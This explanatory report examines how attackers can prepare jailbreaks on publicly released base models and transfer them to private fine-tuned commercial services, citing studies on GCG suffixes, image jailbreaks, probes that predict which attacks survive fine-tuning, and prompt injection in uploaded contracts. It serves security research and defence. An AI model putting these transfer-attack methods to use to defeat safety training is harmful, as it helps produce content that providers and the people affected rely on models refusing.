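# Security risks for commercial AI services built on publicly released base models

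## What does it mean to build a commercial service on a published model?

Many companies that sell AI services build them on a model that another developer has published, rather than training one from scratch. They train the published model further on their own data and offer the result through a website or programming interface. Customers cannot inspect the resulting model, but anyone can inspect the original, including people who want to attack the service. Attackers can practise on the original for as long as they like without the company observing it.

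How much the practice helps depends on what the public and private models still have in common, which depends on how companies make them.

### How a published model becomes a product

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The *weights*, or parameters, are the usually billions of numbers that determine how the function behaves. Someone who has the weights and a fairly short program to run them has the entire model and can copy it, run it offline or alter it.

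A developer starts with random weights and *pretrains* the model on a very large body of text. At each step, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Formally, it searches for weights $\theta$ that maximise $\sum_s \log p_\theta(x_s \mid x_1, \dots, x_{s-1})$, where $x_s$ is the token at position $s$. The pretrained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. The developer therefore adds chat training, on examples of requests with good replies, and safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it learned to refuse.

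*Fine-tuning* is more training of the same kind, but it starts from finished weights and uses a much smaller, more specialised set of examples. For example, an invented company sells law firms an assistant for reviewing contracts. It downloads a chat model from the Qwen family, published by the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tunes it on a few thousand contracts with lawyers' comments. The Qwen checkpoint (a saved set of weights) is the company's *base model*, and the result is its *fine-tuned model*. The fine-tuned model's *lineage* is the record of where it came from and the steps that produced it.

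The company may leave the weights it downloaded unchanged. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), it freezes them and trains a small add-on. A model's weights come in large tables, and for a table $W$, LoRA learns two thin tables $A$ and $B$ and computes with $W + BA$ instead of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two add-on tables that are 16 numbers wide hold about 131,000 in total, less than one percent as many. Training so few numbers reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The service still contains the public weights exactly as the developer released them, plus a small correction.

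Security papers often call the starting checkpoint "pretrained" even when its developer has already given it chat and safety training. For example, *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attacks fine-tuned versions of eight "pretrained" models, all of which are chat or instruction-following releases, such as Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-7b-it. The distinction affects how to interpret results, because a raw pretrained model has had no safety training and so has no trained refusals to break. "Base model" can also confuse readers, since many engineers use it only for the raw version. For security purposes, a provider's base model is whichever published checkpoint the provider started from, raw or not.

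### The developer, the provider and the attacker

The security risks involve three parties. The developer trains the base model and publishes it. The *downstream provider*, such as the contract-review company, fine-tunes it and sells a service. The attacker wants the service to do something its provider does not want. Tan and colleagues describe the same three parties but call them the model distributor, the victim and the attacker.

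That list leaves out customers, who can be attackers or victims. A customer who jailbreaks the assistant is an attacker. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest, which makes the customer the victim. This is an obvious worry for a contract-review service, since the other side in a negotiation wrote much of what the assistant reads.

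Discussions of "open AI" tend to conflate two decisions. The developer decides whether to publish a model's weights for everybody, and cannot reverse publication because people keep their copies. The provider then decides whether to say which weights it used in its own service. The coding-tool company Anysphere, for example, did not name the base model when it launched its Composer 2 model. A provider that does this withholds only which model to download, and the base model remains as public as before.

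That knowledge is useful to an attacker only because of what they can do with a downloaded model. Researchers distinguish between the kinds of access an attacker can have, and the contract assistant can illustrate all of them.

*White-box access* to the assistant means having its weights, and with them its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (calculations of how a small change anywhere would alter the output). Instead of guessing at wordings, an attacker with this access can use the gradients to find changes to an input that make a forbidden answer more likely. Only the provider's own engineers have white-box access, unless somebody steals the model.

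*Black-box access* means sending inputs and reading outputs, which every law firm with a subscription can do. An attacker with a subscription can try one wording after another and learn from the replies. But each attempt costs something and passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can log and count the attempts and close the account.

In the *no-box setting*, the attacker prepares the whole attack without interacting with the assistant. For example, the attacker might put the attack in a contract they are drafting, expecting the opposing firm to upload it to the assistant. They get one try, can't test the attack beforehand, and may never see the assistant's reply.

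On its own, the no-box setting looks almost hopeless for the attacker, but a published base model changes that. Tan and colleagues define a mixed case in which the attacker has no access to the fine-tuned model but knows which base model it came from and has white-box access to that base. The attacker doesn't know the fine-tuning data, procedure or settings. They can still develop and test an attack on the base model, with full view of its internals, before using it on the fine-tuned model. An attack prepared on one model and used on another is called a *transfer attack*.

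Real attackers will often have more access than this definition allows, because they can also buy a subscription to the service. They could prepare attacks on the base model and then try only the few most promising ones on the service. The no-box assumption is useful for testing what attackers can learn from the base model alone, but it probably understates what a paying attacker could do.

### Degrees of openness

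Publishing weights is only one of the things a developer can do. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, separate three components that a developer may release or hold back. Open weights means that anyone can download and run the trained model. Open data means that the developer also publishes what it trained on, from the first web text to the last safety example, or at least a large part of it. Open pipeline covers the rest of what someone would need to understand how the model came about, at a minimum the code for preparing the data, training and evaluation, with documentation. Their classification, as of October 2026, puts the better-known families in these places:

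| Level | What outsiders get | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Use through a service only | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude |
| Open weights | The trained model | Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, Google's Gemma, Mistral |
| Open weights and data | The model and most of its training material | SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Open weights and pipeline | The model and the training code, without the data | ALIA (Spain) |
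| Fully open | Weights, data and pipeline | Ai2's OLMo, Apertus (Switzerland), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

The categories in the table are less distinct than they look. Nvidia holds back some of Nemotron's data because it has no right to redistribute it. One company can also fall into more than one category. OpenAI keeps its main GPT models closed but has published the weights of a separate series, GPT-OSS. Newspapers use "open source" for nearly everything below the first row, though most releases provide less than the term implies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

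Attackers gain the most when a model's weights are released, because white-box methods need the weights but not the data or pipeline. Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and open pipelines can also raise the success rate of attacks, but that open weights help attackers most. Most providers who fine-tune start from a model in the second row of the table, so attackers already have the base model's weights.

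Some providers openly name the models they built on. BgGPT, a Bulgarian model family, continues from Google's Gemma 2, and its models' full names include "Gemma". *BgGPT 1.0* (2024), the paper describing the models, reports that they power a public chat service. Version 3 of SEA-LION, a Singaporean family, continues from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, according to Zingg and colleagues.

These are good examples of declared lineage, but they don't illustrate the security problem well because both teams also publish their own fine-tuned weights. An attacker interested in the Bulgarian chat service can download BgGPT itself and has no reason to work from Gemma. The problem appears in its pure form only when a provider names its base model and keeps its own weights private. The attacker then knows which public model to practise on, while the provider still relies on its own model being out of reach.

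### How much rests on a few families

Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, held more than three million of them in late 2026, but most are hardly used. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer survey, 1.5% of the repositories drew 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads each.

Derived models are concentrated in the same way. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked the new fine-tuned models and adaptations added to the site each month. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama had been the usual starting point, but Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The concentration is strong, but the leading family can change within two years.

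Published counts of models derived from Qwen vary widely. Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from Hugging Face's August 2026 report, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the autumn report, gives more than 170,000. These figures are consistent, since four months at the August rate would add roughly 22,000 to 26,000 models. But Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's own figure in August was over 300,000. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba used a looser definition. For mid-2025, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base and over 200,000 that merely carried a Qwen tag, a gap of about the same proportion. The lower figures are the better measure of how many models were built on Qwen.

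Qwen is a family of more than 460 separate models of different sizes and generations, and a flaw in one may not exist in the others. The number of models exposed to any single flaw is therefore far below 170,000, though it could still be large if the flaw is in a popular checkpoint.

The other reason is that the counts miss the services at issue here. Lambert and Brand identify a derived model by a label on its Hugging Face page that records the parent model. They leave out models with five downloads or fewer, and re-uploads that only repackage a model for use on personal computers. This is a sensible way to measure the public ecosystem, but the contract-review company uploads nothing, so it isn't counted among the derived models. It might show up only as one download of the base model, and Lambert and Brand point out that the same can be true of a large deployment.

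The evidence on companies is indirect. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. These figures give little indication of how many developers sell a fine-tuned model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, but this also measures use of the published models themselves. Named examples are rarer, though the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere in an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, through fine-tuning, compression,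 conversion or other changes.

This evidence is not enough to estimate how many services are exposed, but it makes it likely that private services use the same few model families as public ones, because both kinds of builder choose models based on cost and quality.

A published model may be several generations removed from the original base model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees across 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that the trees vary widely in size and shape. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads are of models at least two derivations away from the original. A provider who builds on one of these may know that model well but have given little thought to the one it was derived from.

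### Why one flaw could reach many services

Tan and colleagues describe a widely reused base model as a "shared attack surface". If a weakness in the base survives fine-tuning, an attacker who finds it once can try it on every service built on that base, including services launched later.

Software has long had a version of this problem. Thousands of programs may rely on one free library, and a bug in the library is then a bug in all of them. The maintainers routinely fix such bugs by correcting a few lines of code, and automatic updates carry the correction to most users. Zingg and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for models. No one can locate the flaw in a table of weights. Light repairs, such as a little extra training against the flaw, are unreliable and sometimes only hide it better. The only sure remedy is to retrain from scratch, which is very expensive. There is also no established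 channel for delivering a repaired model to the people who run the old one, and the developer generally doesn't know who they are.

Fine-tuning makes fixes even harder to deliver. A provider's additional training is specific to the weights it started from, so the provider can't simply swap in a corrected base model. If Alibaba published a repaired Qwen checkpoint, the contract assistant would keep running with the old flaw until its provider noticed the release, repeated the fine-tuning and tested the result. Meanwhile, everyone who had downloaded the flawed checkpoint, including attackers, would still have it.

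## Why would a weakness in the base model survive fine-tuning?

A transfer attack from a base model to a private fine-tuned model can only work if fine-tuning leaves the weakness in place. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so at least some weaknesses are likely to survive. But even a little extra training can break attacks that depend on fine details of the weights.

### The margin argument

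If a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses it, we can define an attack's margin as $m = \ln(p_{\text{comply}}/p_{\text{refuse}})$, which is positive when the model is more likely to comply than to refuse.

In an invented example, attack A has a margin of +4 on the base model, so the model complies about 98% of the time. Attack B has a margin of +0.5, so the model complies about 62% of the time. Fine-tuning lowers both margins by 1.5. Attack A still has a margin of +2.5 and works 92% of the time, while attack B drops to −1 and works only 27% of the time. An attack survives if its margin on the base model is larger than the reduction from fine-tuning.

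The loss differs from attack to attack. If $\theta$ is the base model's weights and $\Delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them, then for small changes

$$m_{\theta+\Delta}(x) \approx m_\theta(x) + \Delta \cdot \nabla_\theta m_\theta(x).$$

The last term multiplies the change in each weight by how sensitive the margin for input $x$ is to that weight. Attack C might look as good as attack A on the base model, with the same margin of +4, but rely on a delicate arrangement of weights. The same fine-tuning would then lower its margin by 6, to −2, leaving it with a 12% chance of working.

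An attacker with the base weights doesn't know $\Delta$, which the provider keeps private, but can compute both the margin and its sensitivity to each weight. The attacker can therefore look for inputs that have a large margin, or inputs whose margin barely changes when the weights change.

The argument is limited because the formula is only an approximation. Tiny changes to billions of weights can also add up to a large shift if their effects reinforce one another, and training a model to refuse a particular kind of attack is meant to produce such a shift. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much fine-tuning changes the effectiveness of real attacks.

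### Public teachers and private students

The earliest experiments were on image classifiers. Developers often build one by copying the layers of a public "teacher" model, adding new final layers and training this "student" on their own pictures. Bolun Wang and colleagues attacked such students in 2018. *Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2019) explains that in this kind of attack, the attacker has white-box access to the teacher but only black-box access to the student. The attacker alters one picture until the teacher's layers turn it into nearly the same internal numbers as a very different picture. The student's new final layers receive only those numbers, so they give both pictures the same label.

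The attack works best if the student's developer freezes the copied layers, because then nothing it relies on changes. It can still work without freezing. According to *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey, the part of the student that extracts features from a picture stays close to the teacher's even when the developer retrains the whole student.

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) found that images made to mislead one model worked better against a second model when fine-tuning linked the two than when they were trained independently. They tested pairs of classifiers trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs. In the independent pairs, each model started from its own random weights. In the linked pairs, either the second model started from the first one's trained weights or both started from a third model's.

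They also found that fine-tuned models were harder to fool directly, at least with a simple one-step gradient attack. This makes raw accuracy a misleading measure of transfer, so they used $\gamma = (a_b - a_w)/a_w$, where $a_w$ is the model's accuracy under direct attack and $a_b$ is its accuracy under the transferred attack. If a direct attack cuts accuracy to 40% and a transferred one cuts it to 50%, $\gamma$ is 0.25. A value near zero means a transferred attack built on the related model works almost as well as a direct one.

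*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes using a pretrained vision model to compute a single perturbation that could mislead several different downstream models. The method targets the early layers, which tend to change little when a developer fine-tunes a vision model.

That explanation doesn't apply well to language models. Tan and colleagues compared the layers of Llama 2 7B Chat before and after five kinds of fine-tuning and couldn't identify any that clearly stayed the same. When they adapted Ban and Dong's method to text, its average success rate was between 1.8% and 11.0%, depending on the base model. If language models inherit weaknesses, the reason must be something other than unchanged early layers.

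### Further training can wear an attack out

Attacks on vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can be fragile. These models have a vision encoder that turns a picture into numbers, a projector that converts those numbers for the language model, and the language model, which writes the reply. An image jailbreak is a picture that makes the model answer harmful requests sent with it.

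Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreak images on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. The images always worked on the model they were designed for but almost never on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Designing an image to defeat eight models at once didn't help it work on a ninth.

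They then tried much more closely related models. They made a picture to attack a model that had gone through its training data once, and tested it on later versions of the same model. On the original, about 87.5% of replies were harmful and useful to an attacker. After two more passes through the same data, the figure was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% with no attack. Shared ancestry alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. Like attack C, these pictures had a large margin that depended on the exact weights.

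The one approach that worked for Schaeffer and colleagues was to design a picture against eight models very similar to the target. The picture succeeded almost as often as a direct attack, except on a target whose training had followed a different sequence of stages. An attacker would rarely have eight such models, but Wang, Wang and colleagues found a way to imitate them using only the base model (*Simulated Ensemble Attack*, 2025).

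The researchers designed a picture on the public model Qwen2-VL while repeatedly making small random changes to the vision encoder's weights, so that the picture had to work on many slightly different versions of the model. They also added a text instruction about how the reply should begin. They then tested the picture and instruction together on versions of Qwen2-VL that they had fine-tuned on 3,927 safety-training examples. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model.

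| Parts that fine-tuning changed | Ordinary image jailbreak | Simulated Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Language model | 43.1 | 93.1 |
| Language model and projector | 46.3 | 92.6 |
| Language model and vision encoder | 0.0 | 89.2 |
| Everything | 0.0 | 86.5 |

When fine-tuning changed the vision encoder, ordinary attack images stopped working completely, while the sturdier ones lost only about a tenth of their effect. On the smaller 2-billion-parameter model, the sturdier images still succeeded 96.4% of the time after full fine-tuning. The margin argument predicts this for an attacker who looks for low sensitivity as well as a large margin.

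The table exaggerates the picture's contribution, though, because the ordinary attack was run without the extra text instruction. When Wang and colleagues removed that instruction from their own method, success on the fully fine-tuned model fell from 86.5% to 17.7%. When they kept it but left out the random weight changes, success fell to 1.9%. So the two parts depend heavily on each other. The scoring is also lenient, because a reply counts as a success if it opens in the intended way and contains no refusal phrase, whatever comes next.

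A second test avoids both problems. Wang and colleagues gave the fully fine-tuned model the picture without the instruction and asked it to continue pieces of text. An automatic classifier rated 52.3% of the continuations as toxic, compared with 5.4% without an attack. With ordinary pictures, the rate was slightly below 5.4%.

The more robust images still transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same model family. The weakness seems tied to a particular set of weights rather than to the whole family.

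### Jailbreaks made on a model's own base

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test on text-only models. They fine-tuned each of their eight chat models on five datasets (two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics). They then created jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that uses a model's gradients to choose text to add to a request.

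Their measure is the *transfer success rate*, the share of all attack prompts that succeed both on the model they were made on and on the target:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{\text{source}}(x_i)\, J_{\text{target}}(x_i),$$

where $J$ is 1 if a separate classifier model judges the reply to prompt $x_i$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. A low rate can therefore mean that the attack was already weak on the source. If only 40 of 100 prompts work on the base and 24 of those also work on the fine-tuned model, the transfer success rate is 24%, even though 60% of the working attacks survived.

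Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks made on a fine-tuned model's own base transferred to it significantly better than those made on unrelated bases. The table shows part of the evidence, with each figure averaged over the five fine-tuned versions of one base. The middle column is for jailbreaks made jointly on Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2.

| Base of the target | Made on the target's own base (%) | Made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna (%) | Made directly on the target (%) |
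|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4 | 40.2 | 47.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4 | 0.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4 | 1.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2 | 19.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8 | 9.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0 | 2.8 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4 | 9.8 | 65.0 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6 | 21.8 | 70.2 |

The middle column's figure is by far the highest in the first row, the only row where that column's source models are close relatives of the target. Using the base together with Vicuna, a close relative, did better than using the base alone, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' result with groups of similar models. The target's own base was the better source in six of the other seven rows and narrowly the worse one in the DeepSeek row.

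The Llama 2 13B row shows that jailbreaks made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna almost never worked on the 13B model's descendants. Llama 2 7B and 13B share a name and developer, but their weights were trained separately. As with Qwen2-VL, belonging to the same family wasn't enough for the jailbreaks to transfer.

The weakness also carried over only partly. GCG prompts made on the base model were between about a third and just over half as effective as those made directly on the fine-tuned model.

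Tan and colleagues sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak to test whether fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals so much that almost any attack would have worked. The fine-tuned models produced almost no harmful replies, and the Llama 2 versions produced none. The general loss of safety that often follows fine-tuning therefore can't account for the pattern.

A bigger reservation is that the fine-tuning was light. Each model made one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, which took about 45 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight high-end processors. Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures lost most of their effect over longer training. A provider who trains for weeks on a large specialised collection may end up with a model much further from the base than any of these.

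### What the base and the fine-tuned model share

These results show that some jailbreaks survive, but not how they differ from the ones that don't. Tan and colleagues looked for the difference in the base model's internal activations using a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from a model's activations.

The researchers used the base model to make GCG prompts for 400 harmful requests, then ran each prompt on several fine-tuned versions. For each version, they labeled a prompt 1 if it succeeded on both the base model and that version, and 0 otherwise. The probe's only input was the list of numbers $h$ that the prompt produced at one layer of the base model. It learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and predicted that a prompt would transfer whenever $w \cdot h + b$ was positive.

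Tan and colleagues trained the probes on labels from all but one of the fine-tuned versions and tested them on the remaining one. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose through the layers and levelled off at around 75% or more from about layer 15 of 32. It held up even when the omitted version was the one for mathematics and none of the others had involved mathematics. So even before a provider fine-tunes the base model, its activations give some indication of which attacks will survive.

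There is some doubt about what the probes detected. Tan and colleagues describe the probe as a test for use on prompts that already work on the base model, but their labelling rule doesn't itself exclude prompts that never worked there, which also get the label 0. If the data included many of these failures, part of the probe's accuracy could have come from recognising attacks that work at all, which is easier than recognising those that transfer.

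Probes also only find correlations. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence that these directions matter with an attack that uses them to steer prompts towards the transferable side. The attack transfers much better than ordinary GCG. They hypothesise that a model's safety behaviour depends on certain directions in its activations, that harmless fine-tuning mostly preserves those directions, and that transferable jailbreaks move the activations out of the region where the model refuses.

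Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a broader version of this idea on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on every model and scored each reply for how harmful and useful it was. A jailbreak's *strength* on a model was its average score over the ten replies. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the margin, because it separates prompts that work reliably from those that work once in ten tries.

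To compare how two models represent text, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in the first model, then did the same for the second. The similarity score is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 60 prompts, the score is 60/140, or about 0.43.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. None of the highly similar pairs among the 380 tested showed weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs still showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be one of several ways transfer can arise. That may be why prompts made on Qwen 7B with Tan and colleagues' own attack worked better on models descended from DeepSeek than on those descended from Qwen.

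Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity deliberately, by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. They mixed in some of the imitator's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. In one case, they trained Qwen2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B, and the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks made on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated, even though the imitator had never seen that model's response to a harmful request. This supports a causal link between shared representations and transfer. A fine-tuned model starts out with its base's representations, so the two are similar without imitation training.

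Evidence is mixed on whether attacks on text models transfer between unrelated models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues, who devised GCG, reported that jailbreaks made on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Angell and colleagues cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) as evidence that such transfer is unreliable, particularly against models with heavy safety training. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing the exact base model.

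*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) traced an inherited behaviour through individual components of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model was given scripts written in PowerShell, a Microsoft language for automating computer administration, and had to classify them as malicious or harmless. The scripts came in 293 pairs, each made up of a malicious script and a harmless one containing the same kind of suspicious command, so that the command alone wasn't enough to tell them apart.

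Fetterman replaced internal signals at selected points and measured the effect on the verdict. The most important route ran from one attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier in the text) in the first layer to a few heads in layer 12. Interfering with four heads in layer 12 cut the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also relied on the same first-layer head and on layer 12, but more heads in that layer contributed. Fetterman concludes that fine-tuning reused an existing route and concentrated it in fewer heads.

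The model uses this route for an ordinary skill and it isn't a jailbreak weakness, so it is evidence only by analogy that fine-tuned models inherit such weaknesses. But it shows in detail how fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while leaving most of its internal mechanisms in place.

### Weaknesses that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can also create new weaknesses, so testing the base model won't reveal every weakness in the models built on it. The most familiar is a general loss of refusals. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the language part of Qwen2-VL 7B on 205,000 general-purpose examples, the share of harmful requests that it didn't refuse rose from 0.4% to 45.4%, with no attack involved. Some of those replies may have been harmless, because the count includes any reply without a refusal phrase. But Tan and colleagues' models remained safe on plain requests, which suggests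 that the effect depends a good deal on the training data and on how researchers measure it.

Weakened refusals also complicate claims about inheritance. One of the ordinary image jailbreaks got a non-refusal from the same fine-tuned model 91% of the time, but the model gave the specific kind of reply the image was designed to produce only 3.5% of the time. Most of the apparent success came from the model's weakened refusals, which an attacker could have exploited without studying the base model.

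Foundation-Sec developed a narrower weakness. In one comparison, it classified every script correctly, while Llama classified 95.3% correctly. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts so that they looked different but did the same thing. Foundation-Sec misclassified 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts as harmless, while Llama misclassified none. In the failures he examined most closely, the inherited route still identified the script as malicious, but later computation reversed the verdict. Fetterman argues that fine-tuning taught the model to associate the usual forms of certain commands with particular verdicts, and that disguising the commands disrupted those associations.

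Fetterman chose these small samples to probe suspected weak points, so they give little indication of how often the model would fail in use. Foundation-Sec was built from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but he compared it with Meta's chat version, so some of the difference could come from Meta's chat training. Even so, an attacker who practised only on the Llama chat model would have seen all 19 of those disguised scripts fail.

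## Do the laboratory results hold for real services?

Most evidence on inherited weaknesses comes from attacks on models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. A company may train its model differently, and it runs the model inside a product with hidden instructions, filters and usage limits. Some of these differences make an attack prepared on the base model less likely to work, while others help the attacker.

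### How the test models differ from products

The table compares the targets in the main experiments by Tan and colleagues with what an attacker might face in practice.

| Test models | Commercial services | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples | Sometimes weeks of further training | Weaker |
| Public datasets | Private, specialised data | Unclear |
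| Mostly 7 to 13 billion parameters | Often much larger | Unclear, possibly weaker |
| Base models from 2023 and 2024 | Newer base models | Unclear |
| Standard prompt formats | Hidden instructions from the provider | Somewhat weaker |
| No separate filters on requests or replies | Often one or both | Weaker |
| Attacker never contacts the model | Attacker can usually buy access | Stronger |

Tan and colleagues examined several of these differences in follow-up tests. They used their own attack, guided by the base model's activations.

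The most important difference between the laboratory tests and real services is probably the amount of training. For one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack worked about equally well regardless of the number of passes through the data and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) tested. But every version was trained on the same 20,000 general-purpose examples, so these were small training runs by commercial standards.

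Adding reinforcement learning from human feedback made more difference. In this kind of training, a separate model scores the replies, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the scores. When Tan and colleagues applied it after ordinary fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell on the descendants of all eight base models. The drop ranged from 5 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B to 13 for DeepSeek 7B, so most of the weakness remained.

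Fine-tuning on private data could make a model easier to attack. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on specialised datasets, particularly legal, cybersecurity and harmful material, were easier to attack than the original model. The contract-review company might therefore weaken its assistant's safety training just by fine-tuning it on contracts. That would help every attacker, though, including those who don't know the base model.

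The evidence on model size is harder to interpret. The attack succeeded about 55% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, compared with 76% for Llama 3 8B. For Llama 2, the figures were 59% for the 70B model and 70% for the 7B model. These results don't clearly show that larger models are safer, because the attack also succeeded less often on the small Llama 3.2 3B (62%) than on the 8B model. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 70B models only with LoRA, which leaves the base weights frozen. On smaller models, the attack did as well or slightly better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning of a 70B model might reduce the attack's success further, though they acknowledge that they don't know.

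Newer base models aren't necessarily safer. The attack worked better on descendants of Llama 3 8B than on those of Llama 2 7B, and better on descendants of Qwen2.5 7B than on those of the original Qwen 7B. But even Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and these comparisons provide little evidence about the much more capable models that providers can download now.

Providers often store a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, but this offers little protection. It changed the attack's success rate by no more than 6 percentage points in either direction.

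Filters probably matter more. A separate classifier can check each request before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the customer. Tan and colleagues' attack prompts contain the harmful request in plain words, so a good classifier would often have something obvious to catch. Tan and colleagues tested several defences, but not a classifier of this kind.

The success rates may also overstate how often jailbreaks produce usable harmful content. Two people read 50 replies from one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B Chat, all of which the automatic judge had counted as harmful. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 were vague, incomplete or relied heavily on role-play.

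The main difference in the attacker's favour is that most services accept paying customers, so an attacker can try prompts on the service itself. In another test, Tan and colleagues let the attacker try prompts on the fine-tuned model and use the results to improve the attack. This raised the attack's success rate against five versions of Llama 2 7B Chat from 66–78% to 75–85%. Two established methods that query the target without studying the base model succeeded no more than 5% of the time.

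That comparison makes querying alone look weaker than it is, because Llama 2 resists these methods unusually well. One of them, PAIR, succeeded on 47% of requests to the original DeepSeek 7B chat model but only 4% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. But querying exposes the attacker to the provider's monitoring.

### Services that retrain the base heavily

Some providers do far more than light fine-tuning. Anysphere's own training, for example, accounts for most of the computing used to make Composer 2. An attack prepared on the base model seems less likely to work on such a product, but the share of computing is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating attempts to be scored, and only part of it goes into changing the weights.

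Research on fingerprints gives some idea of how heavy retraining affects transfer attacks. A fingerprint is an input that makes a model and its descendants give an unusual, prearranged answer, so that the developer can recognise copies. Researchers can create one with GCG, the method Tan and colleagues used for their first jailbreaks. A fingerprint that stops working on a descendant fails in much the same way as an unsuccessful transfer attack.

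Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, made fingerprints on Llama 2 7B and tested them on models derived from it. They also made more robust fingerprints using both the base model and a pruned version (with some parts removed), along with two prompt formats. The table shows the percentage of fingerprints that produced the intended answer.

| Model | Made on the base alone | Sturdier version |
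|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 78 | 98 |
| Two variants trained with PPO | 80 and 84 | 96 and 96 |
| Variant trained with DPO | 34 | 82 |
| WizardMath | 30 | 58 |
| Vicuna | 14 | 56 |
| Chinese-language Llama | 8 | 60 |
| Finance model | 2 | 16 |
| Code Llama | 0 | 12 |
| Llemma | 2 | 4 |

PPO is a common method of reinforcement learning, and DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. Compared with the base model, the ordinary fingerprints worked at least as well on the PPO variants, and the sturdier ones worked almost as well. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can leave a model's response to odd inputs largely unchanged, but a company's reinforcement learning may be much more extensive than in these tests.

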